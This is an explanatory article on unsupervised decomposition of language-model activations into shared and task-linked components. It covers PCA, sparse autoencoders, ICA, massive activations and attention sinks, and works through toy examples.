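# Finding shared and task-linked components in language-model activations without labels

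## Activations, directions and what it means to decompose them

A transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Researchers can split activations into recurring parts, or components, in several ways without specifying the parts in advance. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which activations vary most. Clustering sorts activations into groups. Sparse dictionary learning rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a large learned list.

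Researchers hope that some components match something a person would recognise, such as the language of a text or the task that a prompt sets. A component is *shared* if activations vary along it, or have a constant offset along it, in all or most of the tasks examined. It is *task-linked* if its value differs between tasks or matters for only some of them. Shared components are often much larger than task-linked ones, which is a problem because the usual measures of a good decomposition give more weight to larger components.

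### The residual stream as a matrix

The activations usually come from the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that each layer makes two additions. An attention block gathers information from the current and earlier positions in the text and adds it to the vector at the current position. A feed-forward block then transforms that one vector and adds the result. Leaving normalisation steps aside, the activation at any layer therefore equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

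That sum already decomposes the vector according to what each block added. PCA, clustering and sparse dictionaries instead decompose the same vector using patterns that recur across many tokens, and several blocks may contribute to a single pattern.

We look for directions in an activation, rather than interpreting each of its coordinates separately, because no operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, as Barez and colleagues point out. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and keep the same computation, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to be more meaningful than any other direction. This is an idealisation, because massive activations, which are extremely large values at a few token positions, do occur in a few particular coordinates.

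To search for patterns, researchers record activations at one layer for many tokens and stack them as the rows of a matrix X, with n rows (one per token) and d columns (the width of the model). For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses the output of the middle block over five million tokens of WikiText-103, in ten models. Each row is a point in d-dimensional space, and word order matters only to the extent that the model has already encoded it in each vector.

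### One equation with different constraints

Every method considered here approximates X in the same form:

X = ZD + offset + error

D, the dictionary, has one row per component. Z has one row per token and records how much of each component that token gets. The offset is a single vector b that every token shares, and the error is whatever the reconstruction misses. For one token i and m components this reads

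xᵢ = b + zᵢ₁d₁ + zᵢ₂d₂ + … + zᵢₘdₘ + eᵢ

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that several ways of extracting concepts from image classifiers all minimise the same squared reconstruction error and differ only in what they permit in Z and D. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, start from the same scheme. Both groups worked on vision models, but the algebra does not depend on where the vectors come from. With the offset added, the scheme looks like this:

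| Method | What D may be | What each row of Z may be | Offset b |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Unit-length directions at right angles, at most d of them | Any numbers | The mean activation |
| K-means clustering | Cluster centres, anywhere in the space | A single 1, zeros elsewhere | None |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | No negative entries | No negative entries | None |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Learned directions, usually many more than d | A few positive entries, zeros elsewhere | Learned |

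An SAE is a small network that computes the row of Z from the activation, whereas older dictionary methods solve a new optimisation problem for each activation. Delisle and Tan's SAEs have four times as many directions as the activation has coordinates, and at most 64 of them are active on any token. Non-negative factorisation fits the residual stream badly because activations there can be negative. Researchers who want to use it on language models mostly choose a variant that requires only the amounts to be non-negative.

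The constraints determine what a component is. Without them, you could multiply Z by an invertible matrix and D by its inverse, and get different components with exactly the same reconstruction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) mentions the simplest case, in which the dictionary is scaled up and the amounts are scaled down. In K-means, each component is a cluster centre and each token belongs to only one cluster, so French text about cooking needs its own centre. PCA and SAEs both let a token combine components, but PCA keeps the components at right angles, while an SAE limits how many are active at once.

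### A toy example: centring, variance and similarity

A small set of invented activations makes the quantities easy to check. It has three dimensions and four equally frequent activations: (7, 2, 0) and (13, 2, 0) for task A, and (7, 0, 2) and (13, 0, 2) for task B. The first axis is shared background. It is large throughout, and it takes the same two values in both tasks. The second axis is active only in task A and the third only in task B, so either of them gives the task away.

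*Centring* means subtracting the mean activation from every row. The mean is (10, 1, 1), and the centred activations are (−3, 1, −1), (3, 1, −1), (−3, −1, 1) and (3, −1, 1). Before centring, the average squared length is 113. The mean accounts for 102 of that, and the remaining 11 is the total variance. Centring removes the constant part of the background, 10, but leaves its variation of 3 in either direction. It also removes anything else present to the same degree in every example. Fel and colleagues pointed out in their 2023 paper that if every picture of a dog contains the dog's head, PCA on those pictures may give the head no importance.

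The *variance along a direction* is the average squared length of the centred activations' projections onto it. It is 9, 1 and 1 along the three axes, so the background accounts for 9/11 of the total, or 82%. The direction halfway between the second axis and the negative of the third, which contrasts the two tasks, has a variance of 2. The direction halfway between the second and third axes has a variance of zero, because those two coordinates always add up to 2. The variances along any three perpendicular directions sum to 11. No direction has a higher variance than the first axis, so the first axis is the first principal component, or PC1. The content variance is the variance left after removing PC1, which here is 2 out of 11.

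*Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same direction). On the raw toy data, every pair scores above 0.92, whatever the tasks, because all four vectors point mostly along the background. After centring, the two activations of task A score −0.64, while (7, 2, 0) and (7, 0, 2), which come from different tasks but share a background value, score 0.64. A search for similar activations would therefore group them by background. When the first coordinate is also removed, same-task pairs score 1 and different-task pairs score −1. Something similar happens in real models. Delisle and Tan cite 2021 work by Timkey and van Schijndel in which a few "rogue dimensions" dominated the cosine similarity between word representations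 in context.

### How much a reconstruction explains

The standard score for a reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). If x̂ is the reconstruction of an activation x, and x̄ the mean activation, then

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

A perfect reconstruction scores 0. Guessing the mean every time scores 1. "Variance explained" is 1 minus the FVU.

Suppose a reconstruction of the toy data keeps the background coordinate and replaces the other two with their means. Both (7, 2, 0) and (7, 0, 2) become (7, 1, 1). The squared error is 2 for every activation, so the FVU is 2/11 and the reconstruction explains 82% of the variance, but it removes all the information about the task. A second reconstruction that fixes the background at 10 and keeps the task coordinates explains only 18% of the variance, yet a reader could identify the task from it every time.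 Ranking the two by variance explained would therefore favor the first, even if the goal was to identify the task.

Delisle and Tan make the arithmetic general. With w₁ for PC1's share of the variance,

total FVU = w₁ × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w₁) × (FVU of the content)

When a method rebuilds PC1 almost exactly, the first term is close to zero, and the content error is about 1/(1 − w₁) times the reported error. That factor is 5.5 in the toy data and roughly 890 in the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, so the SAEs there explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the content variance unexplained.

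Perfect reconstruction does not determine the components. A dictionary of the three axes reconstructs each toy activation exactly, with two active entries. A dictionary of (1, 0, 0), (7, 2, 0) and (7, 0, 2) also does so, since (13, 2, 0), for example, is (7, 2, 0) plus six times (1, 0, 0). The second dictionary is sparser, because (7, 2, 0) and (7, 0, 2) need only one entry each, but its "task A" component is mostly background. Sparsity alone therefore does not guarantee that shared and task-linked parts are separated. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that even with a fixed dictionary, several sparse codes can represent the same activation equally well.

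### Two assumptions about the model

All of this is arithmetic that works on any matrix of numbers, including random noise. Interpreting a row of D as something the model represents requires further assumptions, two of which have shaped the field.

Under the *linear representation hypothesis*, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Adding that direction to an activation should push the model's behaviour towards the concept, and an activation's projection onto the direction should roughly measure how strongly the concept is present. The hypothesis has a strong version, which covers all concepts, and a weak version, which covers some. The weak version has plenty of support. Researchers have found single directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, among others, and have shifted models' behaviour by intervening along them. The strong version looks wrong. *Understanding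 Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples: two language models place the days of the week on a circle, and several others place the numbers in two-digit sums on a spiral. A circle needs two directions, so a decomposition that returned only one of them would give two different days the same value.

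The weak version can't be refuted, because if a concept turns out to have no direction, a defender can always reply that it was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. Their best example is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained on its activations to tell whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62–75% accurate. Accuracy reached 99% when the experimenters kept the same model and board but described the pieces as *mine* or *yours*. The survey also separates two claims that people often confuse, that a feature can be read linearly from the activations and that the model uses the feature to produce its output. A classifier can support the first claim, but testing the second requires an intervention.

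The *superposition hypothesis* is that a model stores many more features than its activations have dimensions, in directions that are nearly but not exactly at right angles. This is the reason for giving an SAE a dictionary with more entries than dimensions. If the hypothesis is true, PCA has to mix features together, because it can't return more components than there are dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives, under its assumptions, that the number of features a layer can hold and still expose to linear readout grows exponentially with the number of neurons. This does not establish that trained models use that capacity. The usual evidence for superposition is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues caution that this can happen without superposition. They add that dictionary learning can recover interpretable features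 even where there is no superposition, so an SAE's success does not confirm the hypothesis. The toy data can be represented without superposition because it has three axes in three dimensions.

### What "unsupervised" covers

A supervised method starts with a concept and labelled examples of it, then looks for the matching direction. PCA, clustering and SAEs are unsupervised, so they use no labels. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes concepts as inputs to the supervised task and outputs of the unsupervised one.

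Even when an SAE is trained without labels, researchers often use labels to choose a feature from it. An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, and a researcher who wants the one for, say, the Golden Gate Bridge needs a way to find it. In a steering benchmark that Peng and colleagues discuss, the experimenters used labels to pick the feature that best predicted whether a text contained the target concept, and then strengthened that feature while the model wrote. A report that a method "found" a task-linked component without labels may therefore mean that the component stood out unaided, or that someone searched the whole dictionary using the task labels. The second is much weaker evidence, since a large enough dictionary will contain some good matches by luck.

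The choice of prompts is also a form of supervision, and one that is easier to miss. The concept-extraction methods that Fel and colleagues unified in 2023 run on images of one class at a time. The class label does not appear in the equation, but it determines which images supply the rows of the matrix, and so what can vary among them. In the toy data, collecting only task A prompts would give a mean of (10, 2, 0) and a total variance of 9, all from the background. Every activation would still contain the task A component, but PCA would not detect it because it would be part of the offset. With nine task A prompts for each task B prompt, the two task axes would have a variance of 0.36 each, and the background's share of the total variance would rise from 82% to 93% without any change in the model.

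## Why a few directions dominate activations

The background in the toy example was large by design. Real activations also have a few very large directions, for several reasons that researchers often conflate.

A *constant offset* is a mean activation far from zero. Every token shares it, and centring removes it. *Anisotropy* means that activations mostly point the same way, so two random tokens have a high cosine similarity. An offset is enough to cause it, as in the raw toy activations. A *rogue dimension* is a single coordinate whose values are far larger than the rest, like the first coordinate of the toy data. Rotating that data would preserve the offset's length and the anisotropy, but it would remove the rogue dimension by spreading the large values over several coordinates.

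*Massive activations* occur at only a few tokens and in only a few coordinates. If one token in a hundred has one, a random pair of tokens will rarely include one of those tokens, so the average similarity hardly changes, though the variance can still grow enormously.

### From similar words to rogue dimensions

In 2019 Ethayarajh defined anisotropy as the expected cosine similarity between the vectors of two randomly chosen tokens, and found that almost any two words in the last layer of GPT-2 had a similarity close to 1. Mu and Viswanath had already proposed a remedy for older word vectors, which give each word one vector regardless of context. They subtracted the mean and then removed the top few principal components.

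Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine similarity between random tokens. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two late layers of XLNet, a language model from 2019, one of the 768 coordinates contributed about 99% or more of the total. In the final layer, that coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean of −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.77.

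The rogue dimensions vary a great deal between tokens as well as having means far from zero, so they largely determine which tokens count as similar. If a coordinate with a mean of 180 had the same value for every token, it would push all the similarities towards 1, but the differences between them would still come from the other coordinates. To test whether they did, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the coordinate and compared the similarities before and after. In XLNet's last layer, the new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% after deleting one coordinate and 23% after deleting three. Standardising every coordinate (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) brought the similarities closer to human judgements.

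They also set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated similarity were not the ones that mattered most for the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. The test covered only the last four layers of each model, and massive activations have most of their effect in earlier layers, so the result doesn't show that large directions have little effect across the whole model.

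### How a massive activation forms

In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues systematically described massive activations, which can be a thousand to a million times larger than typical activations. They occur mainly at the first token and at delimiters such as full stops, and they hardly depend on the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how they arise in Llama and Qwen models.

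One or two early feed-forward blocks write them. A feed-forward block in these models multiplies its input by two weight matrices, passes one result through a smooth gating function, multiplies the two results together entry by entry, and maps the product back to the residual stream. For the tokens in question the gating function changes almost nothing, so the output depends on the input quadratically. In the few coordinates that become huge, it is close to

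output at coordinate k ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

where h is the normalised input, s is a direction of length 1, and λₖ is a very large number. Doubling the overlap between h and s quadruples the output. The direction s is nearly the same for all of these coordinates, so a token that lines up with it gets huge values in all of them at once, in fixed ratios. Most tokens barely overlap with s, and nothing unusual happens to them.

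The first token lines up with s because of its position. It can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map moves it towards s. When researchers put each vocabulary item in the first position, over 98% of them produced a massive activation in all seven models tested. The exceptions were mostly rare characters that had received little training. In the early layers, full stops and line breaks also attend mainly to themselves in several heads, so they move towards s in a similar way.

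Later blocks only add to the residual stream, so the huge values stay there until a block near the end adds roughly the same values with the opposite sign. In Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 56 blocks if attention and feed-forward blocks are counted separately, blocks 8 and 10 add the huge values and blocks 54 and 55 cancel them.

### What attention does with them

An *attention sink* is a token that many attention heads attend to heavily, regardless of its meaning. Massive activations help to create sinks through normalisation, which rescales each vector to a fixed length before the next block processes it. For example, the invented activations (1000, 500, 3, −2) and (1200, 600, −4, 1) both become approximately (1.79, 0.89, 0, 0) when rescaled to length 2, because their huge coordinates have the same ratio and the other coordinates shrink to almost zero.

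The attention block therefore receives nearly the same input from every token with a massive activation. An attention head computes a "key" for each token and a "query" for the token it is updating, and gives more weight to tokens whose keys match the query. Since the keys of massive-activation tokens are almost constant across texts, training can shape a head's queries to match them by default.

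A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it can't attend to nothing and needs a default. The head copies a third vector, the "value", from each token, and the first token's value is close to zero. A head that puts most of its weight on the first token therefore adds very little to the residual stream. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, describe this as an approximate "no-op". Some models also have sinks later in the text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) presents evidence that these are fundamentally different from the sink at the start, but does not settle how they arise.

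### Why a few long vectors are enough

A massive activation makes the whole vector at that token very long. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one such vector can give a single direction most of the total squared length. Let M be the squared length of the long vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Now project every activation onto the direction of the long vector. The long vector contributes all of M, and the others contribute some fraction α of R that depends on how well they line up with it. The best single direction must capture at least as much, so its share of the total is at least

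(M + αR) ÷ (M + R)

Suppose a text has 128 tokens and the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. If the others have length 1, M is 10,000 and R is 127, so the share is at least 98.7%, even if α is zero.

The theorem applies to activations that have not been centred, whereas PCA subtracts the mean first. Centring makes little difference here because subtracting a single mean can't remove a value that is huge at one token and absent from the other 127. If a fraction f of the tokens lie at a distance D from the rest, the gap between the two groups contributes f(1 − f)D² to the variance. With f = 1/128 and D = 100, that is about 77.5, against roughly 1 for the ordinary tokens, so PC1 again accounts for about 98.7% of the variance. Centring does remove an offset that every token shares, since then f = 1 and the offset adds no variance.

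Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use "anisotropy" to mean the top direction's share of the squared length, which differs from Ethayarajh's measure. In the example above, this share is close to 1, even though most pairs of tokens may have nothing in common.

The paper's experiments support the proof. In six models, the first token's vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 at the same layers where entropy fell. Entropy here measures how evenly the squared length is spread over directions. In Llama-3-8B, deleting what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token kept entropy at 0.4–0.5 bits, instead of letting it fall to 0.02, and eliminated the attention sinks. In some other models, including Pythia-410M, massive activations form in several stages, and only deleting every stage removed the whole effect.

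### How large PC1 is, and which tokens make it large

Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share of the variance in the middle layer of each model, using held-out text. It was 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and between 93% and 97% in GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and the three larger Pythia models. It was lower in Pythia-70M (82%), Gemma-2-2B (78%) and Gemma-2-9B (69%).

They then recomputed PC1 without the first position of every text, and again without special tokens as well, such as the marker some models put at the start of a text. The texts were at most 128 tokens long, and the first position made up only slightly more than 1% of all tokens.

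| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start marker | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

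In GPT-2 and in Llama with its usual start marker, about 1% of the tokens cause a few directions to dominate. No direction dominates among the remaining 99%.

The Pythia and Qwen results could mean that ordinary tokens share a very large direction, or that massive activations also occur later in the text. Delisle and Tan's results for a related model, Qwen3-8B, favour the second explanation. They excluded tokens by activation length instead of position. Dropping the 0.8% of activations that were more than five times the median length cut PC1's share from 99.7% to 2.9% at layer 7, and from 99.1% to 2.5% at layer 18. Massive activations probably also explain the result for Qwen-2.5-7B, in which about 1.9% of tokens have unusually long activations, and may explain why PC1's share stays at 91% in Llama when the start marker is missing.

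PC1's share therefore depends on the sample as well as the model. Gemma-2-2B has a dominant direction only with its start marker. The share also fell with longer sequences in another of Delisle and Tan's measurements on Pythia-160M. It was 88% when they cut text into chunks of 128 tokens, 67% with chunks of 512, and 33% when they joined texts into sequences of 2,049. Part of the reason must be that each sequence has only one first position, so longer sequences make f smaller in the formula above. A PC1 share is hard to compare with others if it is reported without the sequence length and the treatment of start markers.

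How much PC1 dominates also depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M, PC1 explains 5% of the variance in the embeddings, 21% after layer 1, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3 (counting from 0). It stays above 87% until layer 8, then falls, reaching 6% after the final normalisation. Massive activations appear and disappear across layers in the same pattern. In three untrained copies of the network, PC1 explained at most about 5% of the variance at any layer, so the dominance comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

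### Artefact, background or working part?

The main evidence that a dominant direction is an artefact comes from retraining experiments. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing a few design choices at a time. The table shows the largest activation, the share of heads and positions that met their criterion for a sink (the "sink ratio"), and perplexity, which measures prediction error (lower is better).

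| Training set-up | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| The same, with input normalisation for queries and keys only | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| A gate on each channel that depends on the current activation | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

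With different normalisation, massive activations mostly disappeared while the sinks remained. When the training loss included only later positions, sinks became much rarer although the largest activation grew tenfold. So neither phenomenon requires the other, and a model can predict text equally well without massive activations. This is good evidence that massive activations are a by-product of a common model design. It doesn't show that they are useless in models that already have them, and a model could lose a specific ability without a noticeable change in perplexity.

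On the second reading, the direction is a background that carries almost no information about the text. In Pythia-1.4B, an activation's value along PC1 has a correlation above 0.999 with the activation's length. PC1 also has a cosine similarity of 0.949 with the mean activation, so the offset and the dominant direction lie along almost the same line in that model. Delisle and Tan also tried to predict various quantities from PC1 alone. In eight models, it explained at most 1.4% of the variance in how common the current token is, while the rest of the activation explained over 90%. They also trained classifiers on four tasks covering sentiment, news topics and emotions. Removing PC1 from the activations changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model, and classifiers given only PC1 did little better than guessing.

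The background carries some information. PC1 explained 17–26% of the variance in a token's log position. In Llama-3.1-8B, it also explained 32% of the variance in how unexpected the next token was, possibly because the first word after a start marker is hard to predict.

Interventions provide evidence that the models use this direction. Delisle and Tan replaced each token's value along PC1, in the middle layer, with the average over all tokens. The loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Doing the same to random directions changed the loss by at most about 0.01. They then used the average for each token's position instead. Llama's loss returned to 2.60, and GPT-2's, which had risen from 3.93 to 4.73, returned to 3.93. These two models depend on a large value at the right position, but the value can be the same for every text. Qwen's loss was still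 4.44, as would be expected if its massive activations occur at different positions in different texts.

Removing PC1 from the output of a single early feed-forward block raised the loss even more, to 10.9 in Llama and 10.1 in Qwen. The block in Qwen is one of the two that Sun and colleagues identified as writing the massive activations. Restoring PC1 at the middle layer did not undo the increase in either model, so the layers in between must already have depended on it. In GPT-2 and both Gemma models, however, removing PC1 from either of the two early blocks that write most strongly along it made almost no difference.

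Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that massive activations divide a model's work into stages. Early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it and largely stop mixing, and late layers refine the prediction. Their ablation shows that massive activations cause the compression and the sinks in the models they tested, but not that the compression is useful. Some of what they call compression may also result from measuring it with entropy, because in a set of 128 vectors, a single long one lowers the entropy of the whole set even if the other 127 keep all their detail.

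The retraining and ablation results are consistent if a trained model uses massive activations much as it would use a fixed parameter. Training could have produced another mechanism, but once later layers rely on this one, removing it harms the model. Massive activations can still be interpreted as background, because a constant can be essential to a computation without carrying information about the text.

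Removing PC1 before decomposing recorded activations to find task-linked components seems to do little harm, and leaving it in can distort some methods, particularly sparse autoencoders. If the edited activations go back into the running model, PC1 has to be restored too. Dropping the tokens with massive activations is an alternative to removing PC1, but doing both could discard something useful. After the first position is removed from the GPT-2 data, the new PC1 accounts for only 3.9% of the variance, and there is no longer any reason to assume that it is background.

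## Principal components: directions ranked by variance

PCA returns a first component for any set of activations, whether or not one direction dominates them. It is easy to confuse properties like this, which come from the method, with properties of the activations. Barez and colleagues trace PCA to Pearson in 1901 and Hotelling in 1933. They also mention that Elman applied it in 1991 to the hidden states of a small recurrent network, to follow how those states changed as the network processed a sentence word by word.

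### From the covariance matrix to the components

Let X̃ be the matrix of centred activations, with n rows. The covariance matrix is

C = X̃ᵀX̃ ÷ n

The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix C are the variances of the coordinates. Every other entry is the average product of two centred coordinates, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. For any direction w of length 1, the variance along w is wᵀCw.

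PC1 is the w that makes this number as large as possible. Maximising it with the length of w fixed at 1 leads to the condition

Cw = λw

The equation Cw = λw means that C scales w by a factor λ without turning it. Such a w is an eigenvector of C, and λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by wᵀ gives wᵀCw = λ, so the eigenvalue is the variance along w, and PC1 is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. PC2 has the largest variance of any direction at right angles to PC1, so it is the eigenvector with the second-largest eigenvalue, and so on.

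For the toy data, the rows of C are (9, 0, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1). The −1 appears because an activation with a task A component never has a task B component. The eigenvectors are:

| Component | Direction | Variance | Share | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | (1, 0, 0) | 9 | 82% | High from low background |
| PC2 | (0, 1, −1) ÷ √2 | 2 | 18% | Task A from task B |
| PC3 | (0, 1, 1) ÷ √2 | 0 | 0% | Nothing |

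PC2 is the contrast "A minus B", on which task A activations score √2 and task B activations −√2. Neither task's own axis appears.

No other set of k directions reconstructs the centred data with a smaller squared error than the top k components.

### What the method imposes on the result

Centring makes the third coordinate always equal the negative of the second, so PCA merges the two task axes into one. More generally, the average activations of k tasks differ along at most k − 1 directions. A component that separates tasks is therefore a contrast between them, and a high score could mean more of one task's component or less of another's.

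Orthogonality causes a different problem when the underlying directions are not at right angles. Suppose two independent features each have a variance of 1 and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. PC1 points along the sum of the two directions, with a variance of 1.6, and PC2 points along their difference, with a variance of 0.4, so neither component matches a feature. PC1 accounts for 80% of the variance, but a researcher who tried to name it would be interpreting a mixture of both features.

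The sign of a component is arbitrary, since −w satisfies the same equation as w. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) ran PCA on two models' activations for the same set of mathematical solutions. Symbolic calculus fell at the positive end of PC1 in Llama3-8B and at the negative end in Qwen2.5-3B. They give this as an example of models organising behaviour differently, but reversing the sign of PC1 in either model would remove that difference. The ends opposite symbolic calculus could still differ in substance, but their labels are "conceptual discrete reasoning" for Llama and "combinatorial strategy proofs" for Qwen. Combinatorics is a branch of discrete mathematics, so PC1 may capture much the same contrast in both models.

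Ranking by variance also leaves components undetermined when their variances are equal. If the toy data had a third task with its own axis of the same size, PC2 and PC3 would both have a variance of 4/3. The activations would determine the plane these components span but not the axes within it, so any two perpendicular directions in the plane would be an equally good answer. One such pair contrasts A with B, and C with the average of A and B. Another contrasts B with C, and A with the average of B and C.

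Near-ties are almost as bad, because sampling error decides between them. For n independent draws from a normal distribution, a component with variance λ₁ typically tilts towards one with variance λ₂ by about

√(λ₁λ₂ ÷ n) ÷ |λ₁ − λ₂| radians

With 1,000 draws and variances of 2 and 1, the tilt is less than 3°. With variances of 2 and 1.9, it is around 35°, and the formula is only approximate for a tilt that large. Neighbouring tokens in a text resemble each other, so 1,000 real tokens provide less information than 1,000 independent draws.

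Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* when they tried to follow components from layer to layer. The largest eigenvalues were so similar that the researchers could not reliably match individual eigenvectors. They instead used canonical correlation analysis, which measures how well two sets of components agree, regardless of how each set is rotated. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, PC1 stayed nearly the same between neighbouring layers, while the top three components as a set changed sharply around layers 4 and 12.

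### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses the rotation that makes the components as statistically independent as possible. It usually begins with PCA and then divides each component's scores by their standard deviation, which is called whitening. After whitening, every direction has a variance of 1, so variance can't be used to choose between rotations.

Many versions of ICA look for directions whose scores are far from normally distributed. A mixture of independent sources tends to be closer to a normal distribution than the sources themselves, so the directions with the least normal scores are the best candidates for the sources. If the activations are a linear mixture of independent sources, at most one of which is normally distributed, ICA can recover the sources up to their order, sign and scale.

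If the background in the toy data took the values 10 ± √2 instead of 7 and 13, its variance would be 2, the same as the task contrast's, and PCA could return any rotation of the two directions. After whitening, the four activations lie at the corners of a square, (±1, ±1). The average fourth power of the scores is 1 along either axis and 2 along either diagonal, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. The scores along the axes are further from normal, so ICA returns the background and the task contrast separately.

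ICA doesn't help with three equally common tasks. Only one task is present at a time, so the task components are not independent. After whitening, the three tasks form an equilateral triangle in their plane. The average fourth power is 1.5 along every direction in that plane, so an ICA method that relies on this measure is no better than PCA at choosing axes within it.

Massive activations also affect ICA. A direction with one huge value in every 128 tokens, and zeros elsewhere, has an average fourth power of about 126 after whitening. ICA is therefore likely to isolate this direction before any related to the content. That may help find the background. However, whitening also magnifies directions with almost no variance, including those that contain only noise.

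### Arches and waves

PCA can produce smooth curves from data with no structure worth interpreting. In a random walk through a space with many dimensions, each activation equals the previous one plus a random step. The scores on component k trace a cosine with k half-waves from the beginning to the end of the walk. Component k explains close to 6 ÷ (π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for PC1, 15% for PC2 and 7% for PC3.

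A plot of the first two components shows an arch. If t runs from 0 to 1 along the walk, PC1 is proportional to cos(πt) and PC2 to cos(2πt). Since cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1, PC2 is a quadratic function of PC1, and the points fall near a parabola. Every step was random, so the arch is not evidence of a process that goes out in one direction and comes back.

Gradual change has a similar effect. If activations drift with position in the text, so that their similarity depends mainly on how far apart they are, the components are again close to sine waves. If the order closes into a circle, the waves come in pairs with equal variance. For example, the seven days of the week will form a circle in the top two components if their similarity depends only on how many days separate them and falls with that distance. The circle correctly shows which days are similar, but not whether the model uses it to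 calculate with dates.

A smooth PCA curve of one token's path through the layers is also weak evidence of an orderly computation. Each block adds a vector to the residual stream, so the path would be a random walk if these vectors were unrelated to each other, and PCA can also produce a smooth curve from a random walk. A useful comparison is to replace each step with a random vector of the same length and run PCA again. Shuffling the activations before running PCA would not test this, because PCA ignores their order.

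### Components that track vector length

PC1 may also measure little more than each activation's length. If most activations point in roughly the same direction, differences in length become variance along that direction. The toy data has this problem. Activations with a background of 13 are longer than those with a background of 7, and activation length correlates perfectly with PC1.

One check is to rescale every activation to length 1 and repeat the analysis. If a component's variance mostly disappears, the component mostly reflected differences in activation length. In the toy data, rescaling makes the background coordinate nearly constant (0.96 or 0.99), and the task contrast becomes PC1 with 92% of the variance. The new ranking isn't more correct than the old one.

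Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, compared the first principal component (PC1) with vector length in Gemma 3 4B, using 85 short prompts, some coherent and others contradictory, paradoxical or undecidable. At layer 12, PC1 explained 92.2% of the variance, and its correlation with vector length was 0.99995. After rescaling, PC1's share fell to 26.1%. All the activations came from each prompt's last token, so massive activations at the first token cannot be the cause.

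A two-dimensional plot at that layer shows little besides prompt length. Plots at other layers did not separate the prompts into four groups either. Lee also trained linear classifiers to distinguish coherent prompts from the rest, and tested them only on groups of related prompts excluded from training. Balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 0.69 at layer 12 and peaked at 0.79 at layer 18. Classifiers that used only the prompt's length or wording reached at most 0.54. The activations therefore contained information about coherence, but not along directions with enough variance to stand out in the plots. However, every coherent prompt was written as a control for an incoherent one, so the classifiers may have relied on some other difference between the controls and the rest.

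### Does high variance make a direction important?

Researchers often keep the top components because they expect a model's most important information to vary most. This relies on three assumptions that do not hold in general: that variance in the sample reflects the content of the text, that later layers use whatever varies most, and that directions with little variance can be ignored.

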